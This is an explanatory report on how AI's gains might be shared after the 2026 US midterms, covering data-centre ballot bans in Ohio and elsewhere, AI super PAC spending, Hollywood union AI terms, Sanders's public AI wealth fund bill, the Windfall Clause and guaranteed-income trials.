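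In Trenton, Ohio, 80 per cent of voters approved a 25-megawatt cap on data centres, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that two other Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, passed outright bans with 76 and 77 per cent of the vote. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it. Elsewhere, voters approved short pauses, such as 180 days, to give officials time to write rules, or required officials to get public approval before allowing large projects.

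About half of the measures were in Ohio, where developers are planning or building more than 200 data centres. WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures* reports that 11 of the state's 21 measures were bans, which won 73 per cent of the vote on average. In Piqua, voters banned data centres by two to one and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor, who had approved a project for Meta a year earlier. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* adds that nine communities used wording based on a proposal by Conserve Ohio, a volunteer group that wants a statewide ban on large data centres.

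Ohioans complained mainly about rising electricity bills, but also about noise, water use, pollution and officials who kept projects secret. Few of these complaints were about AI itself. Angela Huffman of Farm Action, who organised against a project in Upper Sandusky, says she does not oppose AI or development in general.

The results probably overstate how strongly the average American objects. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, so towns with angry and well-organised residents were more likely to hold a vote. An Ohio Northern University poll in October found that 55 per cent of Ohio adults opposed building data centres in their communities and 57 per cent supported legal limits on them, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Those majorities are much smaller than the ones the bans won.

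Money seems to have made little difference in these local contests. Data Center Resistance estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to the news outlet Capital B. The group campaigned on the winning side, so its estimate may be too high.

### The exception in Harwood

Harwood, a North Dakota town with fewer than 1,000 residents, rejected one of the milder measures, which would have required public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects. Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America* (2026) gives an unofficial count of 325 votes against out of 430.

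Applied Digital was already building a large data centre there. According to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, construction began less than a month after residents learned of the project in September 2025. The mayor and the local chamber of commerce urged people to vote no. A councilman warned that the company might try to remove its site from the town's boundaries, which would have threatened the town's tax revenue. Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the measure, also blamed the ballot's wording and said that "even I would’ve voted no".

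Harwood's voters may have wanted the data centre. But they voted when hearings could no longer prevent it and the town was already counting on the tax revenue. If they had voted before construction began, they could have demanded better terms without risking that money.

### What a town cannot stop

Many state laws protect vested rights, which let a developer finish a project under the rules that applied when officials approved it. WVXU expects Ohio projects that have permits or are under construction to go ahead largely as planned. National Law Review expects owners of existing data centres to face less competition and perhaps charge higher rents, so the new limits may help them.

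Towns also cannot stop a company from building elsewhere. If a company needs one site and 20 towns are suitable, it can still build after 19 refuse, though the refusals may raise its costs. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that communities should be free to refuse data centres but warns that they will lose the economic benefits. It points to Google's $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia. Google might have expanded there anyway, but the example shows that companies have other places to build.

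A town also cannot decide how companies train or use AI. A ban in Urbana does not require anyone to test a model for safety or share the profits from it. If enough places refused, computing power would become scarcer and more expensive, which could slow AI development. But the companies would still choose which work to cut, and they might keep training their most powerful models and drop something more useful to the public.

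Even so, these votes give towns bargaining power, because AI companies need local land, water and electricity. Towns can use that power to ban projects, or they can require voters to approve each large project and ask for something in return, such as protection from higher electricity bills. The industry has begun to offer terms. After the election, the trade group Infrastructure for America announced a pledge to be more open, invest in communities and avoid straining local power and water supplies. The pledge is voluntary, so towns have reason to get such promises written into permits and contracts.

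### AI money in the congressional elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on the same day. Two rival networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, had tried to influence what the new Congress would do about AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter rules. Meta set up a separate super PAC in 2025, partly to fight state regulation (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

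Much of Public First's money also comes from an AI company, so it does not represent the public against the industry. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, part of the Public First network. Amodei himself gave $1 million. Anthropic stipulated that its gifts to the network's nonprofit could not pay for election campaigning, but such gifts can free other donors' money for campaigning.

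NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million, by its own count, and that ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without its help.

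Leading the Future did badly in contested general elections. Its Republican arm and an allied committee spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham's Senate campaign in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points two years earlier. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future's candidates in close House races in Montana and North Carolina also lost. Most Republicans backed by Public First lost too, so the national swing to the Democrats probably explains much of Leading the Future's poor showing.

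The networks had spent far more on primaries, in which a party's supporters choose its candidate, than on general elections. Using federal records published before election day, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Bores lost in June, but the result is weak evidence that voters opposed regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

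Voters often could not have known that these campaigns were about AI, because both networks' advertisements largely avoided the subject (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). Abdul El-Sayed's win in Michigan's Senate race is better evidence because he campaigned openly on AI. He called it the most important issue of the election and proposed banning superintelligence and creating a federal agency to regulate AI. But he also tied AI to jobs and the cost of living, so his voters did not necessarily choose him for the ban.

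Acemoglu's model predicts that a small elite will spend heavily to offset everyone else's advantage in votes. The elections suggest that this spending works poorly on issues voters notice. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent about $224 million to support Republicans in Texas, and Democrats won nearly every statewide race there. But money may have more effect on decisions that fewer people watch. The 41 winning candidates backed by Leading the Future will help write AI law, and each of them knows who might spend money for or against them in their next campaign.

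### How much AI mattered to voters

Polls seem to conflict on whether AI influenced the result. In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Yet the Cato Institute cites an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena in which less than 1 per cent named them as the most important issue in that vote. It also cites a Gallup poll in which they ranked tenth of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change.

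All three results can be true, because a voter can call many issues major factors but only one the most important. Suppose that, of 100 voters, 95 call the cost of living a major factor, 80 corruption and 56 AI, but only one considers AI the most important issue. AI then scores 56 per cent on NBC's question and 1 per cent on the *Times*'s. If most other issues are major factors for even more people, AI also comes near the bottom of Gallup's list. NBC's data fit this explanation. In several of its exit polls, AI ranked last, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption, although more than half of voters in states such as Ohio and Texas called it a crucial or major factor.

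The issues also overlap. An Ohioan who fears that a data centre will raise her electricity bill might tell the *Times* that her top issue is the cost of living, then tell NBC that data centres were a major factor. Because NBC asked about AI and data centres together, its figure does not separate people thinking about bills from those thinking about losing their jobs or about superintelligence. Exit polls can inflate an issue's importance, since it is easy to agree that something mattered once a pollster has mentioned it.

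An issue that few voters put first can still decide a close race. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. Voters who considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor were more likely to vote Democratic. But many of them may already have been Democrats, and the party was also winning in places where the issue was less prominent. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, cautioned against a simple explanation of the results.

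Politicians can reasonably conclude that most voters will not punish them over AI alone but may do so when it causes visible local harm. Piqua's commissioners lost their jobs over a particular building. Voters have a harder time holding anyone responsible for superintelligence because it isn't tied to a place.

### Hollywood's unions

Unions can bargain over the gains from AI more directly than voters can, because their members can stop work. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023 (DLA Piper, 2023), and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck from July to November that year. Both won limits on AI, and in 2026 both reached new agreements without a strike.

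| Subject | Terms won in 2023 | Terms added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts written by AI | A writer who reworks one gets a first writer's pay, not a rewrite fee; studios cannot make writers use AI | None; the 2023 terms continue |
| Training AI on writers' scripts | The guild reserves the right to argue that this breaks the contract or the law | Studios must tell the guild about licences and discuss payment if it asks |
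| Digital replicas of actors | Studios need consent and must pay | Minimum pay for replicas the studio did not make; consent for dubbing into other languages from July 2027 |
| Performers made entirely by AI | Studios must notify the union and bargain | Studios must show "significant additional value"; the union can seek damages above a human actor's pay |

WGA's *Know Your Rights* explains the reason for the first of these terms. Without it, a studio could have AI write a poor first draft, then hire a writer to fix it for the lower rewrite fee. The rule removes that saving but does not ban AI. LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* reports that writers may use AI themselves if the studio agrees.

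Writers gained less on AI in 2026. According to the WGA's summary, the new contract requires studios to discuss payment for training licences if the guild asks, but not to pay anything. The guild's main aim was to rescue its health fund, which will receive at least $321 million in additional contributions. Writing jobs had also become scarcer, and the threat of a strike is weaker when people are already short of work. The Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild members ratify new contract with studios* (2026) quotes the negotiator John August as saying that members' first reaction was relief at avoiding a strike. In April, 90.4 per cent of voters accepted the deal, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval*. The guild's own staff in Los Angeles were on strike at the time, partly over protections against AI.

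Actors gained more, and their most important new term may be one that protects their ability to strike. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), a studio cannot use an actor's digital replica during a strike if that use would require the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. Without this term, studios could have kept filming with replicas of striking actors. It addresses the fear that automation will make strikes harmless, but it does not stop a studio from using entirely synthetic performers.

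The union relies on the phrase "significant additional value" to limit the use of invented performers. A studio has to show that an invented performer adds something neither a human actor nor an actor's replica could. The union expects only a few unusual cases to qualify, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. But the phrase is vague, and its effect will depend on how arbitrators interpret it. A studio could argue that an invented performer that costs almost nothing allows it to make a film it could not otherwise afford.

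Studios must notify the actors' union when they are paid to license performances to an unaffiliated company for training a commercially available AI system. That requirement does not seem to cover a studio that trains its own private model on the same performances. As with the writers, studios have to discuss payment but do not have to agree to it.

SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) reports that 91.42 per cent of voting members approved the contract in June. Only 19.3 per cent of eligible members voted, which may mean that many were indifferent or felt they had no better option. Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* reports that the film directors' union also reached an agreement, which includes an employer-funded training programme to help directors adapt to AI.

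Both the writers' and the actors' contracts last until 2030, a year longer than usual. The actors' union says the studios asked for the extra year and had to make it worthwhile to members. The extra year extends the protections, but it also means the unions will next negotiate after four more years of progress in AI, when studios may need their members less. The contracts bind only the companies that signed them, so they don't restrict a new company that makes films almost entirely with AI. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union.

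### After the election

The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so by December the Democrats' victory had produced promises but no federal law yet. Representative Greg Casar said the new House majority must protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", and Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas for technology executives. Democrats can deliver the subpoenas because a majority in either chamber can order witnesses to testify and hand over documents, including companies' internal messages.

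Legislation will be harder, because the White House favours light rules and industry self-regulation, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Senator Bernie Sanders has cited the local votes in calling for a national ban on data centres, which has little chance while Trump is president. The Cato Institute sees more room for agreement on narrower subjects such as privacy, children's use of chatbots, government surveillance and autonomous weapons. The new Congress could also leave state laws in place, which would defeat Leading the Future's main aim without needing the president's signature.

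The states are therefore likely to act first. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, has called for an immediate moratorium on data centre projects until the state has stricter rules. Amy Acton, Ohio's governor-elect, proposes a conditional moratorium that would let some projects proceed. Conserve Ohio rejects this as "political doublespeak" and wants a complete pause of at least 12 months. More local votes on financing or prohibiting data centres were due in Arkansas on 1 December and North Dakota on 15 December.

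Conserve Ohio also hopes to put a constitutional amendment on the 2027 ballot that would ban data centres of more than 25 megawatts statewide. The group estimates it has about 150,000 signatures. It needs signatures equal to a tenth of the votes cast in the latest election for governor, and WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026) calculates that high turnout in November has raised the requirement from 413,387 to more than 459,000.

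## Proposals for sharing the gains, and what they would pay

In November, voters could restrict data centres but could not vote on how to share the money AI makes. Proposals for sharing it differ in who pays, whether in cash or in shares, and who controls the assets afterwards. The most detailed is a bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026, which would give the public half ownership of every large AI company in the United States.

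### Half the stock

Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies would pay a tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company as before. The new shares would go into a public wealth fund.

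The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing hardware, advanced robotics or very large AI models. That includes chip makers as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the threshold is based on receipts rather than profit, a company losing money would still owe half its stock. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI work within 90 days. Google uses AI throughout its search engine, so it might need more than 90 days just to decide which parts belong to which business.

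Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI companies built their models from the books, art, computer code and conversations of many generations. The public should therefore share the wealth, he says, as Norwegians and Alaskans share the wealth from oil. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects, in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, that Norway and Alaska saved revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled, whereas no government owns human knowledge. Individual authors own much of the material, and the bill would pay them no more than anyone else. Sanders has a fair argument for some public claim, since the companies mostly did not pay for what they used, but it doesn't explain why the public should get 50 per cent.

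### What $7 trillion would pay

Senator Bernie Sanders' office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, and that a 5 per cent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 343 million people. If valuations halved, the payment would halve too.

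| Value of the fund | 5 per cent a year | Per American | Dividends the companies would have to pay all shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $510 | $350 billion |
| $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 | $700 billion |
| $82 trillion | $4.1 trillion | $12,000 | $8.2 trillion |

Valuations could easily fall that far. The federal government already owns about a tenth of the chip maker Intel. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reports that a sell-off lasting a few weeks cut that stake's value from as much as $61 billion to roughly $41 billion. The bill would soften such shocks by basing each year's payment on the fund's average value over the year.

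To pay everyone $1,000 a month instead of $1,000 a year, the fund would have to be about 12 times as large as Sanders estimates (last row of the table). At today's valuations, the fund Sanders proposes could add to people's wages but not replace them.

It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Under the bill, no payment may require the fund to sell shares. Unless the commission in charge chose to sell some, the money would have to come from dividends, which companies pay to all their shareholders, so they would have to pay out $700 billion to provide $350 billion for the public's half. Yet many of the most valuable AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were not profitable in June, according to *Make AI work for ordinary people* (Munis, 2026). Anthropic's valuation reached about $2 trillion when it listed in November. A 5 per cent dividend on that would cost $100 billion a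 year, while its annual revenue was running at roughly $70 billion.

When reporters asked Sanders what would happen if the companies remained unprofitable, he said that Americans could not lose money on shares they had not bought. That is true of the Treasury, but many Americans already own AI shares through their pension funds, and the tax would halve the value of those holdings.

The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund each year on direct payments, health care, education, housing and the environment. It doesn't guarantee anyone a direct payment, because Congress could spend all the money on hospitals, or fail to agree and spend nothing.

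### Seven commissioners

A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the public's shares. The president would choose its members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would have to confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party. Members could not own AI shares, and they could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving. One party often holds both congressional posts, as the Democrats will from January 2027, although Sanders's office calls the lists bipartisan.

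With half the votes, the commission could usually block a decision but not force one through. It would appoint as many directors as its shares allowed, which Sanders expects to be half of each board. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the company's solvency ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. If managers wanted to release a model that the company's safety staff considered dangerous, the public's directors could refuse to approve it. This would give the public leverage even if nobody needed its labour.

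The tax would be difficult to apply to Anthropic because it covers every class of share, and one class consists of the founders' single controlling share. The company might have to issue a second controlling share to the government, but two shares can't each carry a majority. The Treasury or the courts would have to decide what happened to the founders' control.

Critics worry that politicians would run the companies. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* points out that the bill overrides company rules that let directors or shareholders refuse to issue new stock. The president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in 2025 Trump dismissed members of several commissions with similar protection. A single owner with directors at every large AI company might also weaken competition between them. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate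 rivals, but this ban might stop it from pressing OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down together, the kind of agreement Amodei wants governments to make possible.

The White House can already influence these companies without owning stakes in them. It was instrumental in getting Jensen Huang reinstated as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, when it had no stake in the company, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Sanders's commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, so the public would at least learn how the government was using its power.

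### Would investors stay?

Shareholders would regard a government that takes half of a company without paying for it as expropriating them. Defenders of the tax can reply that a one-time tax on existing wealth can't discourage investments people have already made. But investors who have seen one such tax may expect another, and under the bill the government would keep taking shares after the first payment.

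A new company would owe half its stock as soon as its AI sales passed $200 million. If it was worth $2 billion at that point, one more sale could cost its owners $1 billion, so some companies would hold their sales down. The bill also taxes stock that a company issues later. For each new share it sold to an investor or gave to an employee, it would have to give the fund another.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it owned by a public fund, sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre that adds $10 billion to its value. The company is now worth $110 billion. If the fund still owns half, its stake is worth $55 billion. The new investors hold the $10 billion they paid for, which leaves the original private owners with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. They would break even only if the data centre added $20 billion, twice what it cost.

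Companies could avoid this by borrowing, because the tax doesn't apply to loans, but debt would make them more likely to go bankrupt if AI earned less than they hoped. Sanders might not mind if investment fell, since he wants Americans to be able to slow AI down. But slower growth would also shrink the fund's payments. A revised bill could exempt shares that a company sells to raise new money. The public's stake would then gradually fall below half, but companies would have much less reason to stop investing.

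Existing companies would find it difficult to avoid the bill by moving abroad. The bill would still treat a company as American if its former shareholders kept more than half of it, or if people in the United States continued to run it and it did substantial business there. But the bill could not stop a founder from starting a new company in another country.

Munis reported that no other senator had officially cosponsored the bill. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

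### OpenAI's plan and the tax on wages

Sanders's bill quotes OpenAI in support of a public fund. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, released in April 2026, describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". They include a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. AI companies would provide part of the starting money, and the fund would invest in other businesses as well as in AI, according to corsummit's *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four-day work week*. Spreading the investments would protect people's payments if AI shares crashed, but give the public fewer votes in AI companies. Accounts of the plan give no figure for the companies' contributions, so nobody can calculate what the fund would pay.

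OpenAI also wants governments to rely less on taxing work. The Decoder reports that the company proposes higher capital gains taxes for top earners, and *OpenAI Unveils New Deal Blueprint for Superintelligence* describes a levy on companies that cut their costs substantially by replacing workers with machines.

Suppose workers receive $60 of every $100 of national income and owners of capital receive $40. The government taxes wages at 25 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent, so it collects $15 plus $6, or $21. If AI cuts wages to $30 and raises capital income to $70, revenue falls to $18. The government could get back to $21 by raising the tax on capital income to about 19 per cent. It could also leave the rates alone if AI made the economy a sixth larger.

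The gap is easy to close on these figures, but capital income is hard to tax. Companies can move their profits to low-tax countries more easily than workers can move there. Governments usually tax gains on shares only when the owner sells, so a founder can hold billions in shares for decades without paying tax on the gains. A tax paid in shares, like the one Sanders proposes, avoids this delay. The levy on automation has a different weakness, because it would charge an old insurer that dismissed 500 clerks but might charge nothing to a new one that never hired any.

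The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggest that governments rely first on taxing consumption, and then tax AI systems themselves if those systems come to absorb a large share of the economy's resources. Consumption taxes are harder to escape by moving profits, but they take a larger share of income from the poor, who spend most of it. A government could make up for this by returning the money in equal payments.

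Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that many readers doubted OpenAI's motives for publishing the plan. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, notes that OpenAI published it while facing growing competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* also questions OpenAI's motives but takes the ideas seriously, because public institutions had produced nothing as comprehensive.

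A tax proposal can be right even if it serves its author's interests, and OpenAI would pay some of these taxes itself. The company's response when politicians take up its ideas is better evidence of what it wants. Altman told Sanders that he agreed with public ownership but could not support a 50 per cent stake, which is a reasonable position for someone who wants a smaller fund. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also helping to fund Leading the Future's campaign against strict regulation.

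On 4 November, the day after the midterm elections, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, published an agenda for the 2028 presidential race. It suggests new approaches to employee ownership and profit-sharing, according to *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election* (Jolyen, 2026). Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, replied that the agenda promotes the use of AI but doesn't do enough to stop the gains from concentrating in those companies. Employee ownership would also do little for the people who most need help after transformative AI, because they would not be employees.

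### Federal stakes and "pre-distribution"

President Trump ordered work on a sovereign wealth fund (another name for a public wealth fund) in February 2025. In June 2026 he told reporters that giving Americans pieces of AI companies "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". Mint's *Trump's AI wealth plan* reports that people in the industry were discussing stakes of 1 to 5 per cent. By July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5 per cent of the company (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, 2026). Mint's *Maybe I should do it* (2026) says Altman wanted other leading AI companies to contribute a similar share.

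OpenAI was valued at $852 billion as of June, so a 5 per cent stake would be worth about $43 billion. A fund that paid out 5 per cent of that stake's value each year would give each American about $6. If every company in Sanders's estimate contributed 5 per cent of its stock, the annual payment would be about $102.

Vice President JD Vance defended the idea on a podcast as "pre-distribution". He argued that the industrial revolution caused political turmoil in Europe because it made rich people so much richer, rather than because it put people out of work. In his view, giving poor people money afterwards makes them subservient to the rich, so ordinary people need "a seat at the bargaining table" from the start. Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* says that Trump likes the idea of a controlling stake, but the remark quoted in Financial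 Express' *Trump open to 'Sovereign Wealth' fund for AI stakes, says JD Vance* (2026) mentions only "some stake". Vance did not endorse 50 per cent.

Vance's argument supports Sanders's plan more than it supports a small stake, because an owner of 5 per cent of a company can seldom block its decisions. Administration officials also disagreed about who should hold the shares. Munis reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a state fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the money into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children.

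The government has meanwhile been buying stakes in companies one at a time. CBS News cites a Cato Institute count of 41 companies, but Cato's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* shows that only 15 of those deals had closed. Four more had closed in part, and 22 had only been announced. No formal fund manages the shares, and DeHaven says that Trump cannot create one by executive order. The administration made the deals without congressional approval, and Democrats in Congress have signalled that they want to investigate them.

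### Regulating your own investment

DeHaven's main objection to public stakes is that they give the government a financial interest in some of the companies it is supposed to treat impartially. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of American Action Forum, asks what the Pentagon would do if it owned part of one supplier and a rival offered a better price. AI companies could benefit from the same conflict of interest. If Congress considered a safety rule that would reduce their value by a tenth, the rule would also cut each American's yearly payment under Sanders's plan by about $100, and the companies would surely tell voters so.

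That may be one reason AI companies like the idea. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. Sanders's bill forbids the fund from rescuing a failing AI company. But Congress could still rescue one with other money, and would face more pressure to do so if every voter were a shareholder.

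Governments already profit, through taxes, from the companies they regulate. The United States takes 21 per cent of corporate profits and still fines banks and bans drugs. Norway's government owns about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor and also regulates it, but gives the two jobs to different bodies. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) says critics of public stakes overlook their "civic dividends". A government that owns shares in a company it regulates does have a conflict of interest, but it can limit this by keeping the officials who vote the shares separate from those who write and enforce the rules. Sanders's bill does this only partly, because Congress would both write the rules and spend the dividends.

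### The Windfall Clause

Companies could also promise to share their profits without waiting for a government. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a binding contract between an AI company and an organisation that would distribute the money. The company would owe little or nothing unless its profits reached roughly 1 per cent of the world's economic output, when it would owe a large share of them.

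The contract sets rates that rise with profits, like income tax brackets. Suppose the world economy produces $120 trillion a year. A company might owe nothing on profits up to $120 billion (0.1 per cent of world output), 1 per cent on profits between that and $1.2 trillion (1 per cent of output), and 20 per cent on profits between that and $12 trillion (10 per cent of output). A company with $3 trillion in profits would then pay $10.8 billion at the 1 per cent rate and $360 billion at the 20 per cent rate. The total, about $371 billion, is slightly more than Sanders's fund would pay in a year.

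At these rates, the payment depends heavily on how many companies share the profits. A single company that made $12 trillion would owe about $2.2 trillion, while ten companies that made $1.2 trillion each would owe only $108 billion combined. The clause would therefore raise the most money from a monopoly, but a monopoly would also find it easiest to ignore the contract.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law allows directors to sign such a contract, because windfall profits are unlikely and the promise therefore costs shareholders little on average. It might also please employees, customers and governments. But as a windfall became more likely, the promise would cost more and directors would have more reason to refuse.

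### Who controls the assets

Even if a basic income, a state fund and individual investment accounts all paid the same amount, they would give people different degrees of control over the machines that produced the money. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares the proposals by how much control they would give. Trammell and Ho work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI.

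| Design | A supporter | Who owns the assets | What citizens control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Elon Musk | Private shareholders | Their votes for the government that taxes and regulates companies |
| State-held fund | Sanders | The state | Their votes for the government, which also votes the shares |
| Individual accounts | Bessent | Each citizen | Their own shares, and the votes attached to them, if any |

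Someone with a basic income depends on the government's continued ability and willingness to tax companies. A fund or an account can keep receiving dividends from a company that moves abroad. Musk thinks the Treasury should instead send people money, and he expects AI to produce so many goods that this would not cause inflation. Even if he is right about prices, people would still depend on the Treasury.

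Individual accounts would let people own shares directly instead of through the state. If Sanders's $7 trillion went into such accounts, each American would have about $20,400 in shares. Many Americans might prefer this, since so few trust their government to regulate AI. But millions of small shareholders rarely vote together, whereas a commission could cast half the votes as a bloc. So a state fund could give citizens more influence over AI companies, as long as citizens still controlled the state.

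Account holders might also sell their holdings. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and insiders gained control of much of Russian industry. A government could forbid sales, but then someone with an urgent debt could not use her own property to pay it.

People could use a basic income to buy shares, but Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might provide the shares instead. People may save too little because they are used to living on wages. Concentrated ownership could give a few people too much political power, which would harm even those who chose not to buy shares. And a large fund may be able to invest more cheaply than millions of individuals.

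Trammell and Ho also consider an extreme design, in which each citizen would own valuable equipment with a switch to turn it off. Unlike a dividend, this would let people stop production, or threaten to, as workers can by striking. They acknowledge that millions of off switches on power stations and data centres would be dangerous.

### People outside the host countries

Sanders's bill says the wealth AI generates "must benefit humanity", because all of humanity contributed the knowledge behind it. But the bill would pay only people in the United States. Kenyan novelists and Brazilian programmers also wrote material that AI companies used, so by Sanders's reasoning they have a claim too. If the fund divided its $350 billion a year equally among 8.2 billion people, each would receive about $43 a year.

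Norway's oil fund and many foreign pension funds own shares in American technology companies, and the tax would halve the value of their AI holdings. The bill would therefore transfer wealth from other countries to Americans, even though its justification is humanity's contribution.

Poorer countries may need the money more, because AI could stop them from growing richer the way many countries have, by making goods with cheap labour. That advantage disappears if machines cost less than workers. O'Keefe and colleagues add that automation could hurt poorer countries even if it came to rich countries first, since people who lost their jobs there would buy fewer imported goods. A government without AI companies can tax what foreign ones sell to its residents, but that won't raise much if the residents are poor.

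The Windfall Clause could reach people in these countries because the contract can send the money anywhere. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that taxes mainly benefit citizens of the country that collects them, and do less good per dollar than the best charities. The $371 billion in the earlier example would give everyone in the world about $45 a year. If it went only to the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, who live on less than $3 a day, each would get about $460 a year, raising their income by at least 40 per cent.

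O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three ways to distribute the money, including a Windfall Trust. They want any such body to spend effectively, resist improper influence, have political legitimacy and be acceptable to AI companies. These aims can conflict. Companies might prefer trustees they already know, while people in Kenya or Brazil would have more reason to accept a trust if they had helped choose its trustees.

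The Windfall Trust could pay people outside the host countries, but for now they have no right to any money. A company would first have to sign the clause and then earn a windfall. If it refused to pay, a Kenyan would have to rely on the trust to sue it, probably in an American court.

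## How cash payments and public dividends have worked in practice

A plan to pay people from AI's profits could fail if the money does them little good or if the payments stop. Trials of cash payments give fairly good evidence on the first risk. We can learn more about the second from Alaska and Iran, whose governments promised regular payments to nearly everyone and later let the payments lose value.

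### A thousand dollars a month

One of the largest American trials began in November 2020, when two charities started paying 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund, organised the study. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared these people with 2,000 others who got $50 a month. The larger sum was assigned at random, so later differences between the groups should be due to the money. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their household incomes had averaged about $29,900 a year.

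According to figures revised in January 2026, recipients' own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower than the control group's. They worked one or two hours a week less, and their partners cut back by about as much. For each extra dollar a household received, its other income fell by 28 cents, so an extra $11,400 a year left it about $8,200 better off. The share of recipients with a job was 4.1 percentage points lower, but this figure is uncertain because the estimated fall was 2.3 points using surveys alone and 6.6 using employers' records alone.

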